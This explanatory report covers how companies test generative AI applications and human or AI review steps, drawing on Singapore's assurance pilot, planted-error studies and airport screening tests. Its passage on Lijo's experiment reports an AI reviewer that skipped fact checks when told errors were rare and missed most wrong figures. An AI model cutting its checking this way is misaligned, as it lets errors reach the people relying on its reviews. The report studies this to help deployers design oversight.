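A programme in Singapore tried out tests on AI applications that companies already used, while European standards bodies were still drafting tests for high-risk AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. In the pilot, 17 deployers of generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms, which did most of their testing in March and April, according to the timeline in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025).

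The applications came from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. According to AI Verify Foundation's main report on the pilot, 12 were for the deployers' own staff and five were for customers or the public. Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop. Sixteen were already live, although seven of those were beta versions or open only to selected users.

The deployers volunteered, and each decided which risks mattered most. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, and the published case studies mostly leave them out. The pilot therefore shows how companies test a system when they have a few weeks, limited data and busy experts, but not how accurate the 17 applications were or how many were good enough to use.

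### Why testing the model is not enough

Thirteen of the applications used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the language model the passages it finds. If the search returns last year's fee list, even an excellent model will probably state the wrong fee. Errors can also come from the deployer's instructions to the model, mistakes in company data, or users who phrase questions in ways the developers did not expect. Testing the model alone would find few of these problems.

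AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) describes an application with many such parts. It answers the public's spoken questions using content from a Singapore health website. One program turns the question into text, and others mask personal details, filter harmful content and check that the question is relevant. The system then writes a search query, retrieves passages, generates an answer and converts it to speech. If each of these eight steps worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, at least one step would fail for about 8% of questions.

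Testers can sometimes separate a retrieval problem from a model problem. AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025) covers an assistant that finds and summarises research for a wealth manager's staff. The testing firm LatticeFlow AI designed a test in which the assistant had to find known facts, first in a few relevant documents and then in the full collection. A lower score on the full collection would suggest a retrieval problem.

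However, privacy rules kept the deployer's own prompts and documents out of the assessment, so LatticeFlow AI supplied other data. It mainly tested the underlying model, even though the pilot's ground rules called for tests of the whole application.

### Colonoscopy summaries at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, built a tool that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. A language model extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital worried that a wrong fact or recommendation could harm a patient and create legal risk. It also wanted a more reliable way to evaluate the summaries automatically, because it hoped to use the tool widely without staff checking every case.

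The consulting firm SoftServe tested the tool on about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had recorded the right answers. The hospital first changed its prompt so that the tool listed the eight facts in a fixed format, which a program could compare with the experts' list. SoftServe then made three main checks:

- whether the extracted facts matched the experts' facts;
- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation; and
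- whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts, using the guidelines written as ordinary computer code.

The accuracy figures are confidential, but SoftServe reported that the tool sometimes reached the right recommendation from a wrong fact. This can happen when several findings lead to the same advice. Suppose a guideline calls for an early repeat examination if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. A tool that miscounts the polyps will still give the right advice for a patient who has a large one, but the same mistake could delay the examination of a patient who has only small ones. A tester or doctor who checked only the final recommendation would miss this weakness.

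The computer code was not a perfect reference either, because it did not cover a few unusual cases. When the code and the tool disagreed, someone with medical knowledge had to work out which was wrong. SoftServe concluded that the hospital would still need an expert for such cases.

The test also used only 100 reports. Even if the tool had made no errors in them, the hospital could have been 95% confident only that the tool's error rate was below about 3%. SoftServe acknowledged that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones.

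The case study recommends two changes that would affect human review. The first is to show each extracted fact beside the words it came from, such as the phrase that gives a polyp's size, so that a doctor can check it without searching the report. The second is to send a case to a person when the model has low confidence in a fact. This saves more time, but it works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. One of LatticeFlow AI's tests at the wealth manager checked whether the model's answers were usually correct when it gave them a probability above 90%.

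### Client emails at Standard Chartered

Standard Chartered, an international bank, built a tool that drafts personalised emails for its relationship managers to review and send to wealth management clients. Each draft combines client data, an algorithm's investment recommendations and the bank's market views. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) lists the main concerns, including factual errors, missing information and wording that breaks the bank's rules, such as a promise of returns.

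The bank gave PwC, the testing firm, 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each. Together they created more profiles, including unusual but plausible ones. PwC mostly used AI graders, which are language models that assess another system's output. The table shows what some of the tests measured and adds an error that each test could miss.

| Quality | How PwC measured it | Error the test could miss |
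|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An AI grader looked for statements that the source data contradicted or did not support | A mistake in the source data |
| Completeness and compliance | An AI grader checked drafts against requirements taken from the tool's instructions | A requirement missing from those instructions |
| Robustness | A program compared several drafts written from the same data | The same mistake in every draft |

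The completeness and compliance tests have the most serious gap. If the bank had forgotten to include a necessary risk warning in the tool's instructions, every draft could omit the warning and still get a perfect score. Purolea had a similar problem when it relied on an AI agent to identify which rules applied. The bank could reduce this risk by having a compliance expert write the list of requirements without looking at the instructions.

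PwC's experts also assessed some of the drafts, but they used the same measures as the AI graders. The findings are confidential, and the case study does not describe any changes the bank made because of them. Testing took about 100 hours of the bank's time and 520 hours of PwC's, whereas many other pairs needed 50 to 100 hours in total. Using the AI models cost only a few hundred dollars.

### Corrupted records and hostile questions

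Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data. One solution was to invent cases with known answers. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro did this for Tookitaki's assistant, which helps investigators handle money-laundering alerts by writing a narrative for each alert and answering questions about it.

Resaro used 400 narrative samples, of which 200 were in English and 100 in Mandarin. For the other 100, it corrupted the underlying data with errors such as misspelled names, negative ages and fields that contradicted each other. It also sent the assistant 300 questions, including requests for information the investigator was not allowed to see.

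Because Resaro knew the facts in each case, it could calculate precision (the share of stated facts that are right) and recall (the share of expected facts that appear). Suppose a narrative should contain 20 facts but states only 16, of which 15 are right. Its precision is 94% and its recall is 75%. A tester who measured only precision would miss the narrative's main fault, which is omission.

The corrupted records test how the assistant handles bad data, not whether an investigator would notice a mistake in the finished narrative. To test that, Resaro would have had to give investigators narratives with planted errors.

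AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested a public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval sent the chatbot about 27,000 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 ordinary or unusual conversations on each topic in the airport's information. Because its questions were not fixed, Guardrails AI was able to shift its priorities partway through, after it saw recurring patterns in the answers.

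Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. That is far too few if the prompts are independent. They would give only about a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. The corrected figures strengthen his wider point that testers should look for likely weaknesses instead of sending prompts blindly. Most pairs in the pilot used only a few hundred test cases.

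### Checking the AI graders

Most pairs used AI graders because people could not assess so many outputs. The main report gives the number of these pairs as 13 in a table and 14 in the text. AI graders can make mistakes too, so testers need to calibrate them by comparing their judgements with people's and adjusting the graders until the two agree closely enough.

Guardrails AI used three automated graders for the airport chatbot. One split each answer into claims and checked whether the airport's documents supported them. The others looked for toxic language and for refusals to answer reasonable questions. The firm refined the graders over three or four rounds to match criteria it had discussed with the airport. Reviewers then checked a sample of the results from every topic.

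The calibration was weaker in a test for the drug company MSD, which uses AI to draft clinical study reports (descriptions of a trial's methods and results). According to AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* (2025), Resaro had people check the passages an AI grader had flagged, and concluded that the grader was generally reliable. But checking only flagged passages cannot show how many errors the grader missed. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 passages.

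| | Flagged by the grader | Passed by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passages (50) | 30 | 20 |
| Correct passages (950) | 10 | 940 |

Someone who reviewed only the 40 flagged passages would find that the grader was right about three quarters of them, but not that it had missed 40% of the errors. To find that out, they would also need to check a sample of the 960 passages the grader had passed. Overall agreement with experts is also misleading, since a grader that passed every passage would agree with them 95% of the time.

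A second weakness of the MSD test was that Resaro could not get the original trial documents, so it reconstructed the source information from the finished report and used that as the reference. The reference could therefore have included wrong figures from the report, and it would have lacked any fact missing from the whole report.

Even accurate grades can mislead when testers average them. In the HealthHub test, the firm AIDX scored answers to inappropriate requests from 1, for full compliance, to 5, for a safe refusal. It warned that an overall score of 4.9 could hide critical risks. For example, if 12 of 500 answers scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the simple average would be 4.9. A deployer therefore needs a separate limit on the number of dangerous answers.

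### What the pilot assumed about human reviewers

Twelve applications had a human in the loop, but the main report's risks and metrics do not include how often reviewers catch errors. The case studies of the hospital, Standard Chartered, the wealth manager, Tookitaki, the airport, HealthHub, MSD and the bank UOB do not report it either. One reason is that the pilot's rules allowed only technical testing and excluded checks of whether deployers followed their processes.

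UOB went further and used human review as a reason not to test for a risk. Its chatbot answers staff questions about public company documents, such as financial statements, and staff review and correct the answers before using them. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the bank and PwC rated bias a low to medium risk because this review might reduce it, so they did not test for it. They gave the same rating to the risk that users couldn't see how the chatbot reached an answer, because users could check the original documents. PwC spent about 520 hours on the chatbot but did not test whether users checked those documents.

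This reasoning is particularly weak for bias, because the pattern might appear only when someone compares many answers, as with the loan refusals in two districts. The test provides no evidence of how good UOB's reviewers were.

The wealth manager also relied on its staff who, according to the case study, always reviewed the assistant's output. But it added information about the source documents and whether they were still valid. This is the clearest published example of a deployer improving the review step during the pilot. The change should have helped staff check the facts, though nobody measured by how much.

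The main report suggests that deployers can learn what good and bad results look like from how often reviewers ignore or overrule an application's output. Rejections are useful for this, but output that reviewers accept may still be wrong.

The pilot's methods can therefore help a deployer estimate how often an application is wrong, but not how many of those errors reach a customer or patient. Suppose a test finds errors in 4% of outputs, or 40 in every 1,000. The test report would be the same whether reviewers catch 60% of those errors and miss 16, or catch 30% and miss 28.

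The testers could have measured the difference with little extra work, because they already had outputs and, in several cases, the right answers. At Changi General Hospital, for example, SoftServe could have given doctors who had not seen the experts' answers a mix of correct summaries and some of the wrong ones. The testers checked AI graders against human judgement but did not similarly check the people the deployers relied on.

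### The Starter Kit and later rounds

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write voluntary guidelines for testing applications before launch. The draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of sensitive data and hostile prompts. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 and added biased decisions as a fifth risk.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) divides testing into three steps. The deployer first identifies the relevant risks, decides how much to test and sets acceptance thresholds. It then tests the application's final output and, particularly if the results are disappointing, individual components such as the search system or the filters. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix.

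The kit does not set one threshold for every application, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer questions. This is reasonable, but it lets a deployer choose a threshold its application can easily pass. None of the five risks concerns reviewers who miss errors, so an application could pass every test even if the people checking its output approved everything. A bank that uses the kit also has to consider the MAS guidelines, which cover human oversight.

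In July 2025, the pilot became a continuing programme called the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Tests last up to three months and lead to a published case study, but not regulatory approval. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists "lack of human oversight" among the risks that participants consider.

By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest 13 included a second application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses, and a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which draws on testing of the legal tool, concludes that testers have to check whether answers are correct and complete and whether the cited sources support them.

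In May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation should help deployers find competent testers and may make test results easier to compare.

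## Using AI to check AI output: experiments with planted errors

The AI graders in Singapore's pilot assessed applications during testing. A deployer can also use an AI checker in daily work, when its systems write more than its staff can read carefully. The checker is usually a language model told to look for errors. It can miss an error or flag something that is correct, which is a false positive.

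### Where to put the checker

A deployer can use an AI checker as a filter, so that people read only the outputs it flags, or as a second opinion on every output, with people still reading them all. Either way, the deployer can combine the findings of several checkers.

Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 letters are wrong and that people who read every letter catch 60% of the wrong ones. An AI checker flags 70% of the wrong letters (140) and 5% of the correct ones (490).

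| Arrangement | Letters people read | Wrong letters that escape |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10,000 | 80 |
| Filter, people catch 60% of flagged errors | 630 | 116 |
| Filter, people catch 90% of flagged errors | 630 | 74 |
| Second opinion on every letter | 10,000 | 24 |

The filter saves the most time, but nobody reads the 60 wrong letters it fails to flag. People might catch a larger share of the flagged errors, because they have more time for each letter and 22% of the flagged letters are wrong, compared with 2% of all letters. The deployer has to measure whether they would catch 90%.

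The figure of 24 for the second opinion assumes that the errors people miss are unrelated to the ones the AI misses, and that someone acts on every correct flag. The second assumption can easily fail, and a correct flag catches no error if nobody acts on it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference that gave each of 22,977 research papers a labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, for less than $1 per paper. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper, though many of the papers may have needed no change of view.

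### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general AI models and two commercial review tools. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including mistakes in statistics and in reasoning about causes. The models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important information. Another AI model judged whether each system's comments identified the planted errors. The table shows five of the 11 systems.

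| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

The general models together caught 91 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for papers from eight fields. The best single system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

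All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration (a plan published before the study). Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information. Pooling more checkers of the same kind is unlikely to solve this problem. As in the Purolea case, a separate list of requirements would help more.

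Planted errors are only a rough guide to real ones. People wrote these papers, so an AI-drafted letter may contain different kinds of errors. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors and scores by hand, and nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. Planted errors can also be unusually easy to notice. In *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), human raters judged that 34% of a sample of planted contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text. The detection rates are therefore more useful for comparing checkers than for predicting how many errors a checker will catch in daily work.

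### False positives and reviewers' time

Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. The other 441 comments might be right or wrong, since the original papers had flaws of their own. If a person needs two minutes to assess each one, checking them all would take almost 15 hours for ten papers. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments in total. Many were probably duplicates, but someone who wanted to find all 93 errors would have to sort through them.

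False positives also make up a larger share of the flags when errors are rare. In the letters example, 490 of the 630 flags (78%) are false. If a better drafting model cuts the error rate to 0.5% and the checker stays the same, about 93% of the flags are false. People then have to examine about 15 flagged letters for each one that contains an error. Reviewers who see so many false flags may start dismissing them without checking the letters.

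*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured false positives as well as detection. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and also ran the unaltered papers through 12 systems. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. Flags were classified as false using AI models and automated calculations, without a human check. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

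The checker's instructions affected both its detection rate and its share of false flags. With short instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, and 17.1% of its flags on the unaltered papers were false. With much longer instructions, it caught 61.3%, and only 3.4% of its flags were false. A deployer that compared only detection rates would choose the short instructions and might give its staff much more work checking false flags.

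Flags can also be correct but not worth a person's time. Nguyen and colleagues examined a public review tool that made 27,587 comments, about 20 per review. Users voted on 2.5% of them, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. An AI model sorted the negative votes by likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample. The model classed 39% of the rejected comments as false positives, 33% as trivial or unreasonable requests, and 22% as correct comments that the author had dismissed. A deployer should therefore not count every rejected flag as a false positive.

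A checker that raises many false flags would lengthen the review queue, and the extra work may also make people check less carefully. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a theoretical model of review under time pressure, a longer queue leads reviewers to pass more medium-risk drafts unread and to spend less effort on the rest.

An AI checker can still save time overall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates what would happen if AI replaced one of the two people who normally read each mammogram. People would do 46.4% fewer initial readings, but 60.3% more cases would need arbitration, the extra reading that settles disagreements. Even if each arbitration took as long as five initial readings, total reading time would fall by about a third. In services that let radiographers do initial readings but not arbitration, some work would move to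 more specialised staff.

### How much checking pays

An AI checker with access to the right sources may not use them. Lijo tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with one-page briefs like those in the thought experiment about two analysts. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and at most one figure was wrong. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's filing at a time. Lijo first limited the number of look-ups, and at each limit gave the reviewer 25 briefs that contained a wrong figure.

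| Look-ups | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without look-ups, the reviewer caught none of the 25 errors. It caught eight with one look-up and only four more with the next two. This fits the model in which each extra minute of checking yields fewer errors than the one before.

In that model, the best amount of checking depends on the error rate, but only slowly. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, cutting the error rate to a tenth saves about 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the new rate is still high enough to justify checking. The loss from misjudging the error rate has a simple formula when the worker still does some checking:

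Loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error, and m is the true error rate divided by the rate the worker assumes. In the earlier example, the worker thought the drafting model ten times more reliable than it was. With κ at five minutes, the formula gives a loss of about 33 minutes per draft. If the worker had thought the model ten times less reliable than it was, the loss would be only seven minutes. A worker who is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume a high one.

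Lijo then let the AI reviewer choose how much to check. The instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. The reviewer's choices mostly matched this calculation. When it correctly assumed that 2% of drafts were wrong, it usually checked nothing, and at 10% or more it checked every figure.

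In the most important test, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it caught all 12. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer look-ups per draft and missed nine. This saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused an expected loss of 135 minutes later. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafting model's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

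Lijo warns that the experiment is not direct evidence about people. It tested one model, with the costs written into its instructions, whereas a person might never weigh those costs or might get tired after 50 drafts. But the results are directly relevant to deployers who configure AI checkers. They should not tell a checker that the error rate is low unless they have measured it, and where errors would have serious consequences, they should require it to look up every important fact.

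Zubeldia and colleagues' results support making such look-ups mandatory. One system they tested could open the research that each astrophysics paper cited, but never did, and caught 26.7% of the errors in how the papers described that research. Skepthical, which the researchers built, had to retrieve the cited papers and caught 46.7%. Mandatory retrieval gave no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models' built-in knowledge of the literature seemed better.

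An AI check can also cost more than it is worth. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a cheaper model's 140 drafts contained no natural errors. Having Sonnet check 20 of them cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs itself, and took 3.2 times as long.

### When both checkers miss the same errors

As with two human reviewers, a second checker is valuable only for the errors that the first one misses. If a person misses 40% of errors and an AI misses 30%, and their misses are independent, both miss 12% (0.4 × 0.3), or 24 of 200 wrong letters. With the same individual miss rates, both miss 30%, or 60 letters, if the person misses every error that the AI misses.

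The person and the AI are likely to miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for both to catch. Suppose 140 of the 200 wrong letters contain a false statement and 60 omit something important, and that within each type the person's misses and the AI's are independent.

| | False statements (140) | Omissions (60) | All errors (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches | 112 | 8 | 120 (60%) |
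| AI catches | 126 | 14 | 140 (70%) |
| Both miss | About 3 | About 40 | About 43 |

Based on the overall detection rates, the deployer would expect to miss 24 errors but would miss 43, of which 40 are omissions. A third checker that catches only false statements would find at most three of these, whereas one that catches half of the omissions would find 20, even if it found nothing else.

Checkers from different developers overlap less, but they still share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The reference answers came from 100 people per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 5.1%, whereas independent mistakes would have produced less than one such item. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that a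 panel is worth:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that another panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and found that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training run did not eliminate shared errors. A deployer should not treat agreement among ten AI checkers as ten separate confirmations.

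These results seem to conflict with Litvak's, where pooling helped a lot. One reason is that Kohli's panel decided by majority vote, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it. An error that two of nine checkers notice would count as caught only under Litvak's rule. But that rule also adds up every checker's false positives. If nine checkers each flag 5% of correct letters independently, the rule will flag about 37% of correct letters.

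People and AI may complement each other better than several AI models do. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments on 70 papers with the original human reviews. On average, the AI systems and the people commented on about seven of the same paragraphs per paper, while the AI alone commented on another 15 and people alone on another nine. People wrote most of the comments about a paper's novelty and overall contribution, and the AI more often raised technical details. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people and AI miss different errors, because nobody established which comments identified real errors.

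### Whether people relax after an AI check

A person who knows that a machine has already checked the work may pay less attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) with 42 students who inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others saw marks they believed came from a robot that had inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the task but omitted five defects in the last quarter. Students who saw the marks found 3.3 of those five on average, and those working alone found 4.2.

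Both groups took their time and looked at nearly the whole of each board. The researchers suggest that the students who worked after the robot were less attentive, although they searched for just as long. If so, a deployer cannot rule out the problem by recording how long reviewers spend on each document. The robot was still useful because it marked 91 of the 96 defects, leaving few for people to miss. The effect matters more with a weaker checker. If people's detection fell by the same proportion in the letters example, they would miss about 32 instead of 24 of the 60 wrong letters the AI had not flagged.

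The experiment was small, and inspecting images differs from reading documents. The students' opinion of the robot may also have affected the results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies did not find this drop in effort when people worked with a moderately reliable partner. People may therefore be more likely to reduce their effort when a checker is usually right.

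Radiologists were more sceptical of AI in Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked them. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI, and 13.6% when they didn't.

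Most of the additional corrections removed the AI's false positives. The radiologists also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), mainly because the AI had produced more false positives than the radiologists could remove.

The two studies are compatible, because a reviewer can examine every flag sceptically and still read the unflagged parts with less care. Reviewers' habits may also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing AI-written code left 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience, while their approval rate rose. That study did not involve an AI checker, but it is a reason not to rely for long on results from new reviewers.

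A deployer can limit the influence of the AI's flags by hiding them until the reviewer has recorded their own findings. This takes more time than starting from the flags, and a reviewer who knows that an AI will check the same letter may still read it less carefully. But it keeps the reviewer from assuming that an unflagged letter is safe, and the deployer can see from the separate records which errors the reviewer and the AI each found.

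## Testing a review step before launch: a worked example

Planting errors in the material under review can test both human reviewers and AI checkers. Suppose a bank wants a language model to draft about 500 replies a day to customer complaints, and an employee to approve each reply before it goes out. The bank and its figures are invented to illustrate the method and are not evidence about real reviewers.

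### Which errors matter and who could notice them

The bank first lists the ways a reply could be wrong, what each error would do to the customer, and who could notice it.

| Error | Consequence | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund is too low | Customer loses money | Reviewer with the account record, some customers |
| No mention of the deadline for appealing to an ombudsman | Customer may lose the right to appeal | Reviewer who knows the rule |
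| Another customer's details appear | Breach of privacy | Reviewer with the file, the recipient |
| Reply ignores one of two complaints | Customer has to write again | Reviewer with the original letter, the customer |
| Awkward wording | Mild annoyance | Anyone |

Customers who don't know they can appeal won't complain that the reply failed to mention it, so complaints will not reveal this error. The bank classes an error as serious if it could cause someone to lose money or a legal right, or disclose private data. As with the risk tiers, it classifies errors as if nobody reviewed the replies.

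### Whether the reviewers have enough time

The bank times a few employees as they check every fact in a reply against the customer's file, which takes four minutes on average. At that pace, 500 replies take 2,000 minutes, or just over 33 hours. If each reviewer has five usable hours a day after breaks and other duties, the bank needs seven people. Three people would have 1.8 minutes per reply, which is barely enough time to open the file and read the draft.

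If 600 complaints arrive in one day, the seven reviewers have only 3.5 minutes for each reply, and less if someone is ill. They may also miss more errors if they work without a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Letters are more varied than X-ray images, so the bank should check for a similar decline in its own test.

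Review time also limits how much the bank can save. If an employee takes 12 minutes to write a reply without AI and four minutes to review an AI draft, the bank can work at most three times as fast, however good the model is. Lijo derives this limit for any workflow in which a person checks the output. A business case that assumes three reviewers includes time that the bank could save only by skipping checks.

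### Setting the thresholds before the test

The bank sets its acceptance thresholds before it sees the test results, because a manager who has already seen them may be tempted to call them good enough. It decides that no more than two wrong replies a day may reach customers.

Experts compare 1,000 drafts with the files and find material errors in 20, an error rate of 2%. The true rate could be between about 1.3% and 3.1%. At 2%, the model produces ten wrong drafts a day, so reviewers have to catch at least 80% of them. The bank also requires them to catch at least 80% of omissions, reject no more than 5% of correct replies and take no more than five minutes on average.

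The limit of two wrong replies a day is a judgement, but the bank can check whether it is reasonable. Lijo proposes a break-even cost: the time saved per task divided by the increase in escaped errors per task. Suppose that AI saves eight minutes a reply and that 0.4% of its replies go out wrong, compared with 0.2% of those employees write. The result is 8 / 0.002 = 4,000 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than about 67 hours to fix. To make this comparison, the bank has to audit replies its employees write, and it has to consider customers' losses separately.

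### Planting 60 errors

The bank takes 600 of the drafts that the experts have checked and corrected. Someone outside the reviewers' team puts a wrong figure into 30 of them and removes something important from another 30. The seven reviewers then check all 600 at their normal pace, with access to the files. This takes 40 hours in total, or slightly more than one working day for the team.

The reviewers catch 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%, though the true detection rate could be from about 63% to 84%. They catch 28 of the 30 wrong figures but only 17 of the 30 omissions. The review step fails to meet both the overall threshold and the threshold for omissions.

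A weak review step can also pass a test of this size by luck. Reviewers whose true detection rate is 75% have about a 23% chance of catching at least 48 of 60 errors, which would meet the 80% threshold. With 200 planted errors, the chance of reaching 80% falls to about 6%.

The reviewers also reject 16 of the 540 supposedly correct replies. The bank should examine these before counting them as false alarms, because the answer key may be wrong. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article about planted test cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, describes an analyst who found methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, and the staff who prepared the sample had most likely contaminated it.

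Using the formula for escaped errors, the bank estimates that 2.5 of the ten wrong drafts a day would reach customers (range about 1.6 to 3.7), or about 625 over 250 working days. With only three reviewers, Lijo's curve implies a detection rate of about 46%, so 5.4 wrong replies a day would reach customers.

The estimate also depends on the mix of errors. Half the planted errors were omissions, but if eight of the ten natural errors are omissions, about 3.6 wrong replies get past review each day. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. It also notes that the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient replies caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so real reviewers may not show the large gap in this example. The bank should count the types of error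 in its own drafts and report a detection rate for each.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have used a similar method for more than 20 years. Threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other prohibited item to about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. According to Hofer and Schwaninger, a message also appears if the screener misses the image. Many countries require airports to use the method, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

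*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that threat image projection works as a measurement. The study covered almost 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real items.

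However, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images. Planted errors may therefore show which reviewers or designs are better but overstate how many real errors people catch.

Scoring individuals reliably takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a score reliable enough for a first indication, provided the images were difficult enough. They recommend a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average, if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. Each reviewer at the bank sees only eight or nine planted errors, so the bank can judge the review step but not the individual reviewers.

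The airport's average score also rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Some projected images look artificial because, for example, a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 600 images on 83 screeners and found that poor alignment made threats easier to detect. About one image in six had this fault, and they estimate that without it the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted error in a letter could be more obvious, for instance if it contradicts the next sentence.

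### Why the real detection rate may be lower than 75%

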